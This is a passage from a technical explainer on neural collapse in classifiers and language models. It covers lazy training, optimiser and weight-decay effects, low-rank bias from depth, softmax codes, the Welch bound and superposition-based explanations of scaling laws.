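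### When wide networks keep their initial features

In some settings, a very wide network fits its training data while hardly changing its features, which is called lazy training. Suppose the score is the sum of the contributions of N hidden units, divided by √N. If every contribution changes by 1/√N in the right direction, the score changes by 1. With N = 10,000, each unit needs to change by only about 1%, so the features stay near their random starting points and the angles between them stay nearly the same. In the infinite-width limit, a fixed table of similarities between inputs, the neural tangent kernel, describes the whole course of training. Jacot and colleagues describe earlier findings on collapse in this regime, including those of *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024), as mostly negative.

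This does not contradict the width theorem, partly because of how the network scales its output. If the sum is divided by N instead of √N, each contribution has to change by about 1 regardless of width, so the features must move. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the size of the initial weights, the learning rate and the width together determine whether an infinitely wide network is lazy. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) works out conditions under which wide classifiers stay lazy.

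Training time matters too. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, scaled the last layer's initial weights by α/√N and found that training stays nearly lazy for a time proportional to α√N. With α fixed, a network of width 10,000 stays lazy ten times longer than one of width 100. With α proportional to 1/√N, the lazy period does not depend on width. Two researchers who train the same pair of networks for the same number of epochs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about width if they scale the outputs differently.

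In the networks studied by Jacot and colleagues, weight decay eventually ends the lazy phase. Training first fits the labels in roughly 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate, and the usual tools for lazy training describe this phase. Weight decay of strength λ takes effect over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, during which the layers become balanced and the features collapse. With λ = 0.001, this second phase is about a thousand times longer than the first. If training stopped when the training error reached zero, a wide network would still have almost its original features.

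Rupa's networks had widths of up to 1,024, used weight decay, and trained long enough for their features to change a lot, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the infinite-width limit. Under the depth-width law for linear networks, features also change less in wider layers, even though that theory describes the end of training.

### Weight decay and the choice of optimiser

In the unconstrained model, any method that reaches a global minimum ends at a simplex. Zhu and colleagues found collapse whether they trained with stochastic gradient descent, Adam or L-BFGS. But some optimisers do not minimise the penalised loss. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues compared two ways of applying weight decay. Coupled weight decay, used in Adam, adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales the result for each weight. Decoupled weight decay,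 used in AdamW, rescales only the gradient of the fitting error and shrinks the weights separately.

In a collapsed network, the head's K weight vectors must add up to zero. With cross-entropy, the gradients of these vectors always add up to zero, because the predicted probabilities add up to one. The cross-entropy loss therefore cannot change the sum of the vectors during stochastic gradient descent, and weight decay shrinks it exponentially towards zero.

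AdamW behaves differently because it rescales every entry of the gradient. The proof covers an extreme version that keeps only the sign of each entry, with the features fixed at a simplex. In each coordinate, one class has a negative gradient and the other K − 1 have positive ones, so the signs add up to K − 2 instead of zero. Decoupled weight decay balances this constant push when each coordinate of the sum of the class weight vectors has size (K − 2)/λ, which is 80 for ten classes and λ = 0.1. Coupled weight decay can reverse the signs once the weights are large enough, and with a suitable decreasing learning rate the sum returns to zero.

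The experiments covered 3,888 runs with a 9-layer ResNet and a 9-layer VGG on three small image datasets. About 2,500 of the runs reached 99% training accuracy. The table shows results for three of the six optimisers, and lower is better in every column. The first column of results comes from a single shared setup, and the others come from each optimiser's run with the best-aligned head.

| Optimiser | Within-class scatter, shared setup | Within-class scatter, best run | Uneven spacing of class means, best run | Misalignment of head and means, best run | Size of the head's sum, best run |
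|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.00002 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 8.09 |

AdamW left more scatter than the other optimisers in the shared setup. But in its best run, which used a weight decay of 5 instead of 0.05, the features were at least as collapsed as with the other optimisers, and only the head failed to fit the pattern. Feature angles can therefore still collapse under AdamW, although this may take much stronger weight decay.

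Part of the failure in the head may also be harmless. In the sign-only proof, the weight vector of each class ends with +1/λ in its own coordinate and −1/λ in the others. With ten classes, any two of these vectors are 53 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees in a simplex. Subtracting the mean of all the class vectors from each one leaves the predictions unchanged and produces an exact simplex. Zhao and colleagues measured alignment without this step, so their experiments do not show how much of the misalignment in trained networks would remain after it.

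Weight decay also had a clear effect when the optimiser stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues kept the total weight decay fixed but gradually shifted it from decoupled to coupled. The sum, spacing and alignment all improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, strengthened the effect of weight decay. Two networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with momentum of 0.7 and 0.9 reached almost the same training loss but differed considerably in how collapsed they were.

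### Why depth makes free features realistic

The theory discussed so far offers little reason for collapse to keep improving as a network grows, but Súkeník and colleagues proved a result that does so for depth in ResNets and transformers. As the number of blocks L increases, every global minimum of the loss gets closer to a global minimum of an unconstrained features model. In that model, normalisation fixes the length of the features, and the penalty applies only to the head.

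Many small steps incur a smaller weight-decay penalty than a few large ones. Suppose each block multiplies a number by 1 + x, and the network has to multiply it by eᵃ overall. With a large number of blocks L, x ≈ a/L is enough, and the sum of the squared weights is L·(a/L)² = a²/L, which goes to zero as L grows. For a = 1, the penalty is about 0.1 with ten blocks and 0.01 with a hundred. The proof extends this to whole datasets by moving the training images one after another along smooth paths to their target positions. In a deep enough network, the blocks can therefore put the features anywhere with almost no penalty, as the unconstrained model assumes.

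Width barely affects this result. The blocks of a ResNet need only four units per layer to move the features, although the feature dimension must be large enough to contain the simplex. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that the distance from collapse shrinks with depth L at least as fast as 1/√L, apart from logarithmic factors. For features of fixed length, a small distance is proportional to the angle, so this bound on the within-class angle halves when the depth quadruples. The bound applies to the best possible solution, which training may not find, but their depth sweep on images and film reviews showed the same trend.

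The result depends on how many linear layers each block has. The proof with constant weight decay covers blocks with one. If each block has two, as in the original 18- and 34-layer ResNets, the small step is a product of two weights, so each must be about √(a/L). The squared weights then add up to a constant, however deep the network is. For these blocks, the proof by Súkeník and colleagues requires weight decay to shrink with depth, faster than 1/log L, in every layer except the head. With constant weight decay, they found a dataset on which deep networks of this kind do not approach collapse even at their global minimum. The best arrangement in general is still unknown.

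## Can depth favour a different arrangement of the classes?

Depth can favour an arrangement other than the simplex when a classifier ends in several ordinary layers without shortcut connections. At the optimum, the features of each class still merge, but the network can fit the labels with smaller weights if the class means occupy fewer than K−1 dimensions, which leaves some classes closer together than in a simplex. Even so, trained networks often reach a simplex, especially wide ones. For deep residual networks, Súkeník and colleagues proved that the best solutions approach neural collapse.

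These results come from the deep unconstrained features model. Like the ordinary unconstrained features model, it treats the features H as free variables, but it multiplies them by several weight matrices instead of one. Without non-linearities, the scores are Z = W_L ⋯ W₁H. In this section, L counts these weight matrices, including the head, but not the layers that produce H. The ordinary model has L = 1, and a model with L = 4 has three layers between H and the head.

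### Why a product of matrices is larger in fewer directions

A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions. These amounts are its singular values, and its rank is the number that are non-zero. Weight decay penalises the squared norm of the matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values.

Suppose two matrices each have norm 1. If the norm of both is concentrated in the same direction, their product also has norm 1. If it is spread equally over the same nine directions, each matrix has nine singular values of 1/3. The product then has nine singular values of 1/9, so its norm is √(9/81) = 1/3, two thirds smaller than in the first case.

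The loss compounds with every extra matrix. The scores are a product of L+1 matrices, counting H. If each has norm 1 spread equally over r shared directions, the product has norm r^(−L/2). A simplex uses r = K−1 directions, so Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, compare it with an arrangement of rank r through the ratio

‖Z_simplex‖ / ‖Z_rank r‖ = ((K−1)/r)^(−L/2).

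With ten classes and r = 3, the simplex produces scores 1/3 as large at L = 2, 1/9 as large at L = 4 and 1/81 as large at L = 8.

The formula assumes that all the matrices have the same norm and that each one stretches the directions the previous one produces. Gradient descent brings linear layers close to this state even without weight decay, because the initial mismatch between neighbouring layers becomes negligible relative to the weights as they grow.

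Larger scores help only if the correct class still scores highest. Fewer dimensions leave less room between classes, so the correct score exceeds the others by a smaller share of the total. A low-rank arrangement does better when the scores grow enough to outweigh this loss.

### From one counterexample to a general result

*Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) gave the first proof that a collapsed arrangement is not always optimal. The model has ReLU layers, squared-error loss and weight decay on every matrix. They built a better solution by drawing a set of points, joining every pair with a line and giving each class one line. Five points have ten lines, enough for ten classes. In the intermediate layers, each point has its own dimension, and the mean of a class has equal entries in the two dimensions for the ends of its line and zeros elsewhere. Ten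 classes then need five dimensions instead of ten, and the number of dimensions grows only as the square root of the number of classes.

With squared error, the network is trained to output a different one-hot vector for each class, and these vectors span K dimensions. The last ReLU restores the missing dimensions by setting negative values to zero, which raises the rank of the matrix from five to ten. In the resulting penultimate features, after centring, two classes are 87 degrees apart if their lines share a point and 115 degrees apart if they do not. In a simplex, every pair is 96.4 degrees apart.

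This solution has a lower loss than the collapsed one if L = 3 and K ≥ 10, or if L ≥ 4 and K ≥ 6. Collapse remains optimal in this setting if there are two classes or if L = 2. At any optimum, all penultimate features of a class provably coincide. The low-rank bias therefore changes the between-class angles but leaves the ideal within-class angle at zero.

Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, studied cross-entropy. Low cross-entropy requires only that the correct class score highest, so the score matrix can have a low rank. With linear layers and weight decay, they proved that a simplex is not the best solution if L = 2 and K ≥ 6, or if L ≥ 3 and K ≥ 4. For ReLU layers, they proved the same if L = 4 and K > 16, or if L ≥ 5 and K ≥ 10, under a technical assumption about the global mean.

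The difference between the losses probably explains why extra linear layers made the class means closer to orthogonal in the squared-error networks of Jacot and colleagues. Linear layers at the end of such a network have to carry all K directions of the one-hot targets, because no ReLU follows that could restore a missing one, so they cannot reduce their weight norm by dropping directions.

The 2026 paper removed weight decay altogether. Cross-entropy then has no minimum, because once every training image has the right label, scaling up the scores always lowers the loss. The weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. Once the loss falls below log 2, that direction approaches a stationary point of another problem, which is to minimise

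‖H‖² + ‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²

while keeping every correct score at least 1 above every other score. The quantity to minimise is the one that weight decay penalises, so gradient descent has the same preference for few directions without any explicit penalty. Garrod and colleagues proved that the simplex is again not the best solution if L = 2 and K ≥ 6, or if L ≥ 3 and K ≥ 4.

### The price of each arrangement

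The proof compares the simplex with an arrangement of the K classes in K/2 opposite pairs. Each pair has its own direction, with one class at either end. Paired classes are 180 degrees apart, and classes from different pairs are 90 degrees apart. With ten classes, the closest classes are only 6.4 degrees closer than in a simplex, but the arrangement needs five directions instead of nine.

With one image per class, the smallest sum of squared weights that keeps the lead of 1 is

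- (L+1)(K−1) for the simplex;
- (L+1)(K/2)·2^(2/(L+1)) for opposite pairs.

The extra factor arises because a class leads the rivals at right angles to it by only half as much as it leads its partner. The product of all the matrices must therefore stretch each direction by 2 instead of 1. When the stretch is divided equally among L+1 matrices, each needs a stretch of only 2^(1/(L+1)), which gets closer to 1 as L grows, while the saving from using half as many directions does not shrink.

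Opposite pairs have a lower regularization penalty when 2^(2/(L+1)) < 2(1 − 1/K). At L = 1, the left side is 2, so the condition never holds. At L = 2, it is 1.59, and the smallest even K that satisfies the condition is 6. At L = 3, it is 1.41, and four classes are enough. For an odd number of classes, Garrod and colleagues give the leftover class its own direction.

The table applies these formulas to ten classes and adds a third arrangement, in which the class means are evenly spaced on a circle. Each entry is the smallest sum of squared weights divided by the number of matrices.

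| L | Simplex (9 directions, closest classes 96.4° apart) | Opposite pairs (5 directions, 90°) | Circle (2 directions, 36°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.1 |

With just one extra layer, the simplex has a higher objective value than opposite pairs. The circle's value is extremely high in a shallow model but the lowest of the three at L = 8. Other arrangements with three or four directions could have even lower values at intermediate depths.

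### An even circle at infinite depth

For any score matrix with singular values σᵢ, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce it is (L+1) times the sum of σᵢ^(2/(L+1)). As L grows, each non-zero term approaches 1, so the sum of these terms approaches the matrix's rank, and the best arrangement is the one with the fewest directions that still classifies every image correctly. Two directions are enough for any number of classes, but one is enough for at most two, because on a line a class can have the highest score only towards one of the ends.

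Garrod and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite depth, the optimal rank-two arrangement places the class means evenly on a circle. With K classes, neighbouring means are 360/K degrees apart, or 36 degrees for ten classes and 3.6 for a hundred. Even spacing is optimal because the closest pair of classes determines how large the scores have to be. The theorem covers only arrangements in which all features within a class are identical, the class vectors are equally long, and the score matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues.

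Garrod and Keating had earlier reported a compatible result with weight decay. If the penalty weakens fast enough as L grows, at most two singular values of the optimal score matrix, scaled to norm 1, stay non-negligible. The others are zero or shrink at least exponentially with L.

At finite depth, the evidence is numerical. In every rank-two solution the 2026 team found by training models with L = 10, the classes were evenly spaced around a circle. At L = 4, solutions of rank r gave the correct class almost the same lead, relative to the size of the scores, as a model with L = 1 and a feature layer only r wide. This suggests that the L = 4 solutions are the softmax codes that such a narrow layer forces.

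### Confidence is not separation

Low-rank arrangements reach a lower training loss by making the scores larger, even though the angle between the closest classes is smaller. Suppose ten classes have one image each, L = 4, and each of the five matrices has norm 3.5. With a simplex, the correct class scores 2.16 higher than every other class, and the softmax gives it a probability of 49%. With opposite pairs, the correct class scores at least 4.70 higher, and its probability is 93%. Both models classify every image correctly and have the same total squared weight.

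The order reverses if the scores have the same overall size. For scores of norm 1, the lead is 0.33 with a simplex and 0.22 with opposite pairs. Garrod and colleagues describe this as the difference between discrimination, which depends on the direction of the scores, and confidence, which depends on their size. Improving either lowers the cross-entropy loss, and depth makes confidence easier to obtain in few directions. They suspect that low-rank solutions therefore overfit more.

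### Why collapse still appears

Garrod and colleagues proved that the simplex remains a local optimum even when it is a worse solution. Every small change to the arrangement raises the loss, so gradient descent can stay there. Garrod and Keating found that, with weak weight decay, some collapsed solutions are also stationary points with no direction of downward curvature. In the model with L = 1, by contrast, training can leave every other stationary point and reach the simplex. Training a deeper model can stop at several different arrangements, depending on where it starts.

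Early training tends to favour few directions. The 2026 analysis uses a special starting point from which the singular directions never rotate and only the singular values change. This starting point requires K to be a power of two, but simulations from small random weights behaved in much the same way. While the scores are small, each singular value a grows at a rate close to a^(2L/(L+1)), so its relative growth rate is about a^((L−1)/(L+1)). At L = 1, this exponent is 0, so all singular values grow at nearly the same relative rate, and a smaller correction makes them more equal. At L = 3, the exponent is 1/2, so a singular value four times as large as another grows twice as fast in relative terms.

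The paper calls this a "rich-get-richer" effect. Small initial differences widen, and a few directions may dominate by the time the scores are large. The simplex becomes stable only when the average singular value exceeds (L−1)/(L+1) in the model's units. This threshold is 0 at L = 1, 1/2 at L = 3 and close to 1 in very deep models. In simulations with 16 classes and L = 3, starting from larger weights gave a higher final rank, as expected if training spends less time below the threshold.

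Random initialisation in a wide network works against this effect:

1. At the start, all scores are nearly equal, so the softmax gives each class a probability of about 1/K.
2. The gradient of the loss therefore pushes the correct score up by 1 − 1/K and each wrong score down by 1/K. As a matrix with one row and one column per class, this push is exactly a simplex.
3. The push reaches the scores through products of random weight matrices. In wide layers, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the products change little except the overall scale. In narrow layers, they strengthen some directions and weaken others.

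Garrod and colleagues proved that the first change in the scores becomes exactly proportional to a simplex as the width goes to infinity and the initial weights go to zero. The singular values then start out almost equal, so the rich-get-richer effect has little difference to amplify before the scores are large enough for the simplex to be stable. Simulations with ten classes and L = 3 were consistent with this. In wider models, the first update and the scores after tenfold growth were both closer to a simplex, and the final rank was higher.

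Garrod and Keating had proposed a more heuristic reason. Many settings of the weights produce the same scores, and the number of dimensions along which these settings can vary grows with width. For wide layers, the simplex has about (K−1)/r times as many of these dimensions as an arrangement of rank r, or three times as many for K = 10 and r = 3. Gradient descent might therefore be more likely to reach a simplex, but their argument does not track the weights through training, whereas the later theorem does so for the first step.

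Width can thus worsen the final value of the training objective. In the 2024 experiments, Súkeník and colleagues found that wide models usually reached collapse and ended with a higher loss than narrow ones, which found low-rank solutions. Weight decay had the opposite effect on collapse, which never occurred when the decay was very strong and sometimes occurred when it was very weak.

### How many directions trained networks use

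The singular values of a trained network are rarely exactly zero, so the 2026 paper reports an effective rank. It divides the singular values by their sum, treats the results as probabilities and takes the exponential of their entropy. Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3. If one of the three is a tenth as large as the other two, the effective rank is 2.3. A perfect simplex of ten classes has an effective rank of 9.

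In the deep unconstrained features model with ten classes, the average effective rank fell as L rose from 1. It also varied between runs of the same size. With L = 3 and width 100, one run ended at 8.9, almost a simplex, and another at 4.3.

The team then trained real networks, a 20-layer ResNet followed by fully connected ReLU layers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 4,000 and 5,000 epochs respectively, without weight decay. They ran each setting with five random seeds. With a single final layer, every effective rank was about 9. Adding up to seven more layers of width 50 lowered the effective rank, more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With three final layers, widening them from 50 to 200 units generally raised it again. These are the most direct tests of the claim that depth and width have opposite effects, but they vary only the layers added after the ResNet.

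Experiments with weight decay also found low ranks. In their 2024 paper, Súkeník and colleagues attached five fully connected layers to the same type of ResNet and applied ordinary weight decay, but at strong settings of 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on MNIST. The class means in the third of these layers had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST, whereas neural collapse would give rank 10. The features still collapsed within each class. On CIFAR-10, the rank fell below 10 only when weight decay was high.

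Ordinary classifiers without extra layers can lose dimensions too. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) compared normal training with training that starts from very small scores, for instance because a high softmax temperature divides them by a large constant. The network must then increase its scores before the loss can fall. It does this partly by aligning the strongest directions of successive layers, so their singular values multiply and a few directions outgrow the rest. The table gives the number of singular values of the final score matrix above a small threshold, which is a looser measure than the effective rank.

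| Dataset | Network | Rank after normal training | Rank after starting from small scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 18-layer ResNet | 99 | 59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34-layer ResNet | 99 | 72 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 34-layer ResNet | 99 | 42 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 50-layer ResNet | 99 | 27 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 34-layer ResNet | 512 | 122 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 50-layer ResNet | 947 | 128 |

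Normal training used every available dimension on the first two datasets, so these depths alone did not produce a low-rank arrangement. In the 34-layer network on the full ImageNet, the rank could not exceed the feature dimension of 512. Starting from small scores reduced the rank in every row, but not consistently more in deeper networks. The deeper network kept more dimensions on CIFAR-100 but fewer on the 100-class version of ImageNet. The networks in the ImageNet rows also differ in feature dimension, so those rows do not isolate the effect of depth. On CIFAR-10, the rank stayed at 9 with either starting point.

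Architecture may also explain why low-rank arrangements did not appear in the 2020 study that discovered neural collapse. Garrod and colleagues point out that most networks in that study had residual connections, and that VGG, which has none, showed the weakest collapse. In a plain layer, every direction that reaches the next layer needs some weight. A shortcut connection passes on all directions without using any weights, which removes much of the advantage of using only a few.

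## What happens when there are more classes than feature dimensions allow?

When a classifier with d feature dimensions has more than d+1 classes, its class vectors cannot form a simplex ETF, and at least two of them must be 90 degrees apart or closer. The features of each class can still merge into one point, so this limit affects only the angles between classes. Language models, whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in their vocabulary, have far more than d+1 classes. The two-billion-parameter Gemma model examined in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) has 256,128 tokens and 2,048 feature dimensions.

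### Why depth cannot lift the limit

A simplex of K class vectors needs K−1 dimensions. Extra layers can rearrange the class means within the d dimensions available, but they cannot add a dimension to the penultimate feature. Because the head is linear, the scores cannot have a rank above d either. Depth can only reduce the number of dimensions used, as it did in the low-rank solutions, which used fewer dimensions than the network had.

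Going slightly past the limit barely reduces the angle between the closest classes. Alcala and colleagues use Rankin's bound, a classical result showing that once K is at least d+2, some pair of class vectors must be at most 90 degrees apart. Up to K = 2d, the vectors can still be arranged so that no pair is closer than 90 degrees, but beyond that some pair must be. For example, a 34-layer ResNet has 512 feature dimensions, so it could place ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 500 opposite pairs, each at right angles to all the others. The closest classes would be only 0.06 degrees closer than in a simplex.

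### How much overlap is unavoidable

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a short proof of how much K vectors of length one must overlap in d dimensions when K is greater than d. The proof uses a table with K rows and K columns that holds the cosine between every two vectors:

1. Each vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the eigenvalues of the cosine table add up to K.
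2. At most d eigenvalues are non-zero, because the vectors have only d dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal K/d, which gives K²/d.
3. This sum equals the sum of all the squared cosines in the table. Removing the K entries on the diagonal leaves at least K(K−d)/d.

Dividing by the K(K−1) remaining entries gives a minimum average squared cosine of (K−d)/(d(K−1)). The largest value cannot be below the average, so

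largest |cos| ≥ √((K−d)/(d(K−1))).

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest absolute cosine between any two class means. When the number of classes K is much larger than the feature dimension d, the bound is close to 1/√d, so quadrupling d roughly halves it.

The table applies the bound to a small language model with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. It also shows the approximate cosine of the closest pair for vectors pointing in random directions.

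| Feature dimension d | Welch bound | Equivalent angle | Closest pair among random directions | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 83° | 0.65 | 49° |
| 256 | 0.062 | 86° | 0.36 | 69° |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 88° | 0.18 | 80° |

Random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, which is within 4% of the minimum in every row. A wider feature layer therefore lowers the average overlap even if training doesn't arrange the classes. Training can do much more to separate the closest pairs, but it cannot always reach the Welch bound, which requires every pair to have the same absolute cosine. This is possible only if K ≤ d(d+1)/2, a limit of 2,080 vectors in 64 dimensions.

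The bound also uses only the absolute value of the cosine, so two opposite vectors count as overlapping completely, although for a classifier they are as far apart as two classes can be.

### Softmax codes and the one-versus-rest margin

Jiang and colleagues use a measure that suits classifiers better, the one-versus-rest margin. They scale every class vector to length one and find the distance from each vector to the convex hull of the others, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The margin is the smallest of these distances, and a softmax code is an arrangement of class vectors that makes it as large as possible.

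For a feature of length one, this distance is also the largest amount by which the correct class's score can exceed the highest score among the other classes.

With four classes in two dimensions, the best arrangement is a square, with class vectors at (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1). The margin is the smallest distance from any class vector to the convex hull of the others. For (1,0), that hull is a triangle with one side running from (0,1) to (0,−1) through the origin. The distance from (1,0) to that side is 1, and by symmetry it is the same for the other vectors, so the margin is 1. Squeezing the square into a rectangle whose neighbouring vectors are alternately 60 and 120 degrees apart reduces the margin to sin 60°, or about 0.87.

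Minimising the absolute cosine would instead place the four vectors along lines 45 degrees apart, and whichever way each one pointed along its line, two of them would be only 45 degrees apart.

In two dimensions, a softmax code always spaces the classes evenly around a circle, and its margin for K classes is 1 − cos(360°/K) when K is at least three. The margin is 1.5 for three classes, 1 for four, 0.69 for five and 0.19 for ten. Higher dimensions allow much larger margins for the same number of classes. For 29,233 classes, the bounds of Jiang and colleagues guarantee that a margin of at least 0.35 is possible with 64 dimensions and 0.49 with 1,024. Alcala and colleagues proved that the margin is always below 1 when K is more than twice the number of dimensions.

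### When training should produce a softmax code

Jiang and colleagues proved their results for the unconstrained features model with cross-entropy loss. They fixed every feature and weight vector at length one and divided the scores by a temperature that approaches zero. At low temperature, the image with the smallest lead dominates the loss, so the best solution maximises the worst lead. They found that:

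- The head's weight vectors form a softmax code.
- The features of a class merge into one point, unless the class is a "rattler", which has room to spare because its distance to the others is above the minimum.
- If there are no rattlers, features and weight vectors coincide exactly when softmax codes are also the solutions to the Tammes problem, which asks how to place points on a sphere so that the closest two are as far apart as possible.

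The team proved that the two problems have the same solutions for d = 2 and for K ≤ d+1, and conjectured that they always do. Alcala and colleagues extended the proof to every K from d+2 to 2d.

They also showed that when softmax codes have the same margin, the temperature can determine which has the lower loss. Six classes in four dimensions can form a tetrahedron plus an opposite pair, or two triangles in perpendicular planes. The closest classes are 90 degrees apart in both. At low temperature, the loss depends mainly on how many other classes are 90 degrees from each class. This averages 2.7 for the tetrahedron and pair and 3 for the triangles, so the tetrahedron and pair have the lower loss. At high temperature, the loss depends on the total squared cosine, which is 3.33 for the tetrahedron and pair and 3 for the triangles, so the triangles have the lower loss.

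Jiang and colleagues tested the predictions in an 18-layer ResNet, a 121-layer DenseNet and a 50-layer ResNeXt. They reduced the feature dimension to 10 for CIFAR-100 and for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and used 512 dimensions for a dataset of 10,000 faces. During training, the scatter within classes and the misalignment with the head fell towards zero, and the margin rose towards the best value found by numerical search. On the faces, lower temperatures gave larger final margins.

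A softmax code does not determine which class takes which position. In a ResNet with two-dimensional features trained on cars, trucks, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, cats and dogs ended up as neighbours in all five runs. With the head fixed so that cats and dogs were opposite each other, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two arrangements that made them neighbours. The network's tendency to place similar classes together therefore helped accuracy.

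When the team replaced the fixed vector lengths with ordinary weight decay and trained on 30 classes with two-dimensional features, the class means had different lengths and uneven spacing. Each weight vector still pointed the same way as its class mean, but the ratio of their lengths varied from class to class. The same happened in the unconstrained features model, so the cause was not a lack of flexibility in the network. Softmax codes therefore describe networks with normalised features, such as face recognition systems, better than classifiers trained with ordinary weight decay.

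### Hyperspherical uniformity

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap*, instead describe the spread of the classes by treating the centred class means, scaled to length one, like charges that repel each other on a sphere. Each pair adds an energy that rises as the two points get closer, such as one divided by the squared distance between them. The class means are spread most uniformly when the total energy is lowest.

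The lowest-energy arrangement is a simplex when K ≤ d+1 and d mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite points when K = 2d. As K grows with d fixed, the points approach an even covering of the sphere.

With each pair counted in both directions, the energy is 5 for the square and 6.33 for the 60-degree rectangle, so the square is better by both energy and margin. The margin depends only on the most crowded class, whereas every pair contributes to the energy. The best arrangement can also depend on how steeply the energy rises at short distances. For six classes in four dimensions, an energy of one divided by the distance is lower for the two triangles, while one divided by the fourth power of the distance is lower for the tetrahedron and pair.

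In a network trained on the ten MNIST digits with two-dimensional features, the final average energy was close to the theoretical minimum of 0.917. This differs from the uneven spacing that Jiang and colleagues found under weight decay, but they tested 30 harder classes instead of ten easy ones. The energy also fell to a low value on CIFAR-100 with 64 feature dimensions, too few for a simplex, but the head's weight vectors had started close to the minimum because random directions in many dimensions are already nearly uniform.

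### Does overlap explain why larger language models have lower loss?

The prediction loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, roughly as a power of their size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) attribute part of this to shrinking overlap between the vectors a model uses to store more items than it has dimensions, which they call superposition.

They first studied a toy model that compresses a list of 10,240 numbers, most of them zero, into d dimensions and then reconstructs it. Each position in the list has its own vector. If only item j is active, the output for item i has an error proportional to the dot product of their vectors. The loss is the squared error, so it should fall in proportion to the squared cosine of the angle between the vectors, or as 1/d.

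The researchers used weight decay to control the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the model stored only the most common items, and the loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. With a modified version that pulled every vector towards length one, the model stored all the items. As the dimension d increased from 8 to 1,024, the loss fell as d to the power −1.01, −1.0 and −0.89 for three patterns of item frequency, close to the predicted −1. It fell faster when a few items were much more common than the rest, but token frequencies in text are not that skewed.

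They then measured the heads of four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared cosine between the tokens' weight vectors fell roughly as 1/d, although the data were too noisy to fit a line. Across four text datasets, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models.

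The link from overlap to loss is an approximation that assumes the overlaps are small and the feature before each token points exactly along that token's weight vector, as in a collapsed network. Under these assumptions, the cross-entropy contains a term proportional to the sum of the squared cosines. The approximation leaves out scatter among the features that precede the same token.

The 1/d trend in the heads is weak evidence for the mechanism, because random vectors would show the same trend. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the fits support an empirical connection but do not show what makes the loss fall throughout the network.

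Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so the fitted exponent can mix the effects of width and depth. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) separate these effects by modelling the loss as the sum of a term proportional to 1/width, a term proportional to 1/depth, a term for training time and a constant. The formula fits Pythia and Chinchilla well, but they caution that Pythia covers too narrow a range of sizes to determine the width and depth terms. By their formula, when a model has the best shape for its parameter count, width accounts for twice as much of the remaining loss as depth.

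Token vectors are nearly perpendicular in some language models but not in others. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared the input token vectors in dozens of open models. In most of the larger models, the cosines between vectors clustered around zero. In a group of generally narrower models, the average cosine was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all models in this group use the same vectors for input tokens and for the head.

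An average cosine of 0.1 means the average squared cosine is at least 0.01, about ten times the minimum for 1,024 dimensions. Much of this could come from a component that all the vectors share, which has no effect on the softmax probabilities. Liu, Liu and Gore scaled the head's vectors to length one but did not centre them, so their overlaps include any shared component.

The 1/d pattern cannot continue indefinitely, because the minimum overlap reaches zero when d equals K. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, the researchers expect the power law to break down once a model's width matches its vocabulary size. The Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens would need a feature vector 125 times as long to reach that point.

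## Do larger language models move closer to neural collapse?

The evidence conflicts. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained small language models of many sizes and found that the larger ones were more collapsed by most measures. Abrahao measured 14 public models, the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest, and found no consistent trend. Some of Wu and Papyan's measures change when feature vectors get longer, which explains part of the disagreement. The two studies also differed in their texts, their training and how they counted classes.

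### Next-token prediction as classification

A language model takes a stretch of text, the context, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its layers turn the context into a penultimate feature h. Each token is a class, so the class "cup" consists of all the contexts that came before "cup" in the training text, and its class mean is the average of their features.

Neural collapse normally appears under four conditions, and Wu and Papyan point out that language modelling breaks all of them:

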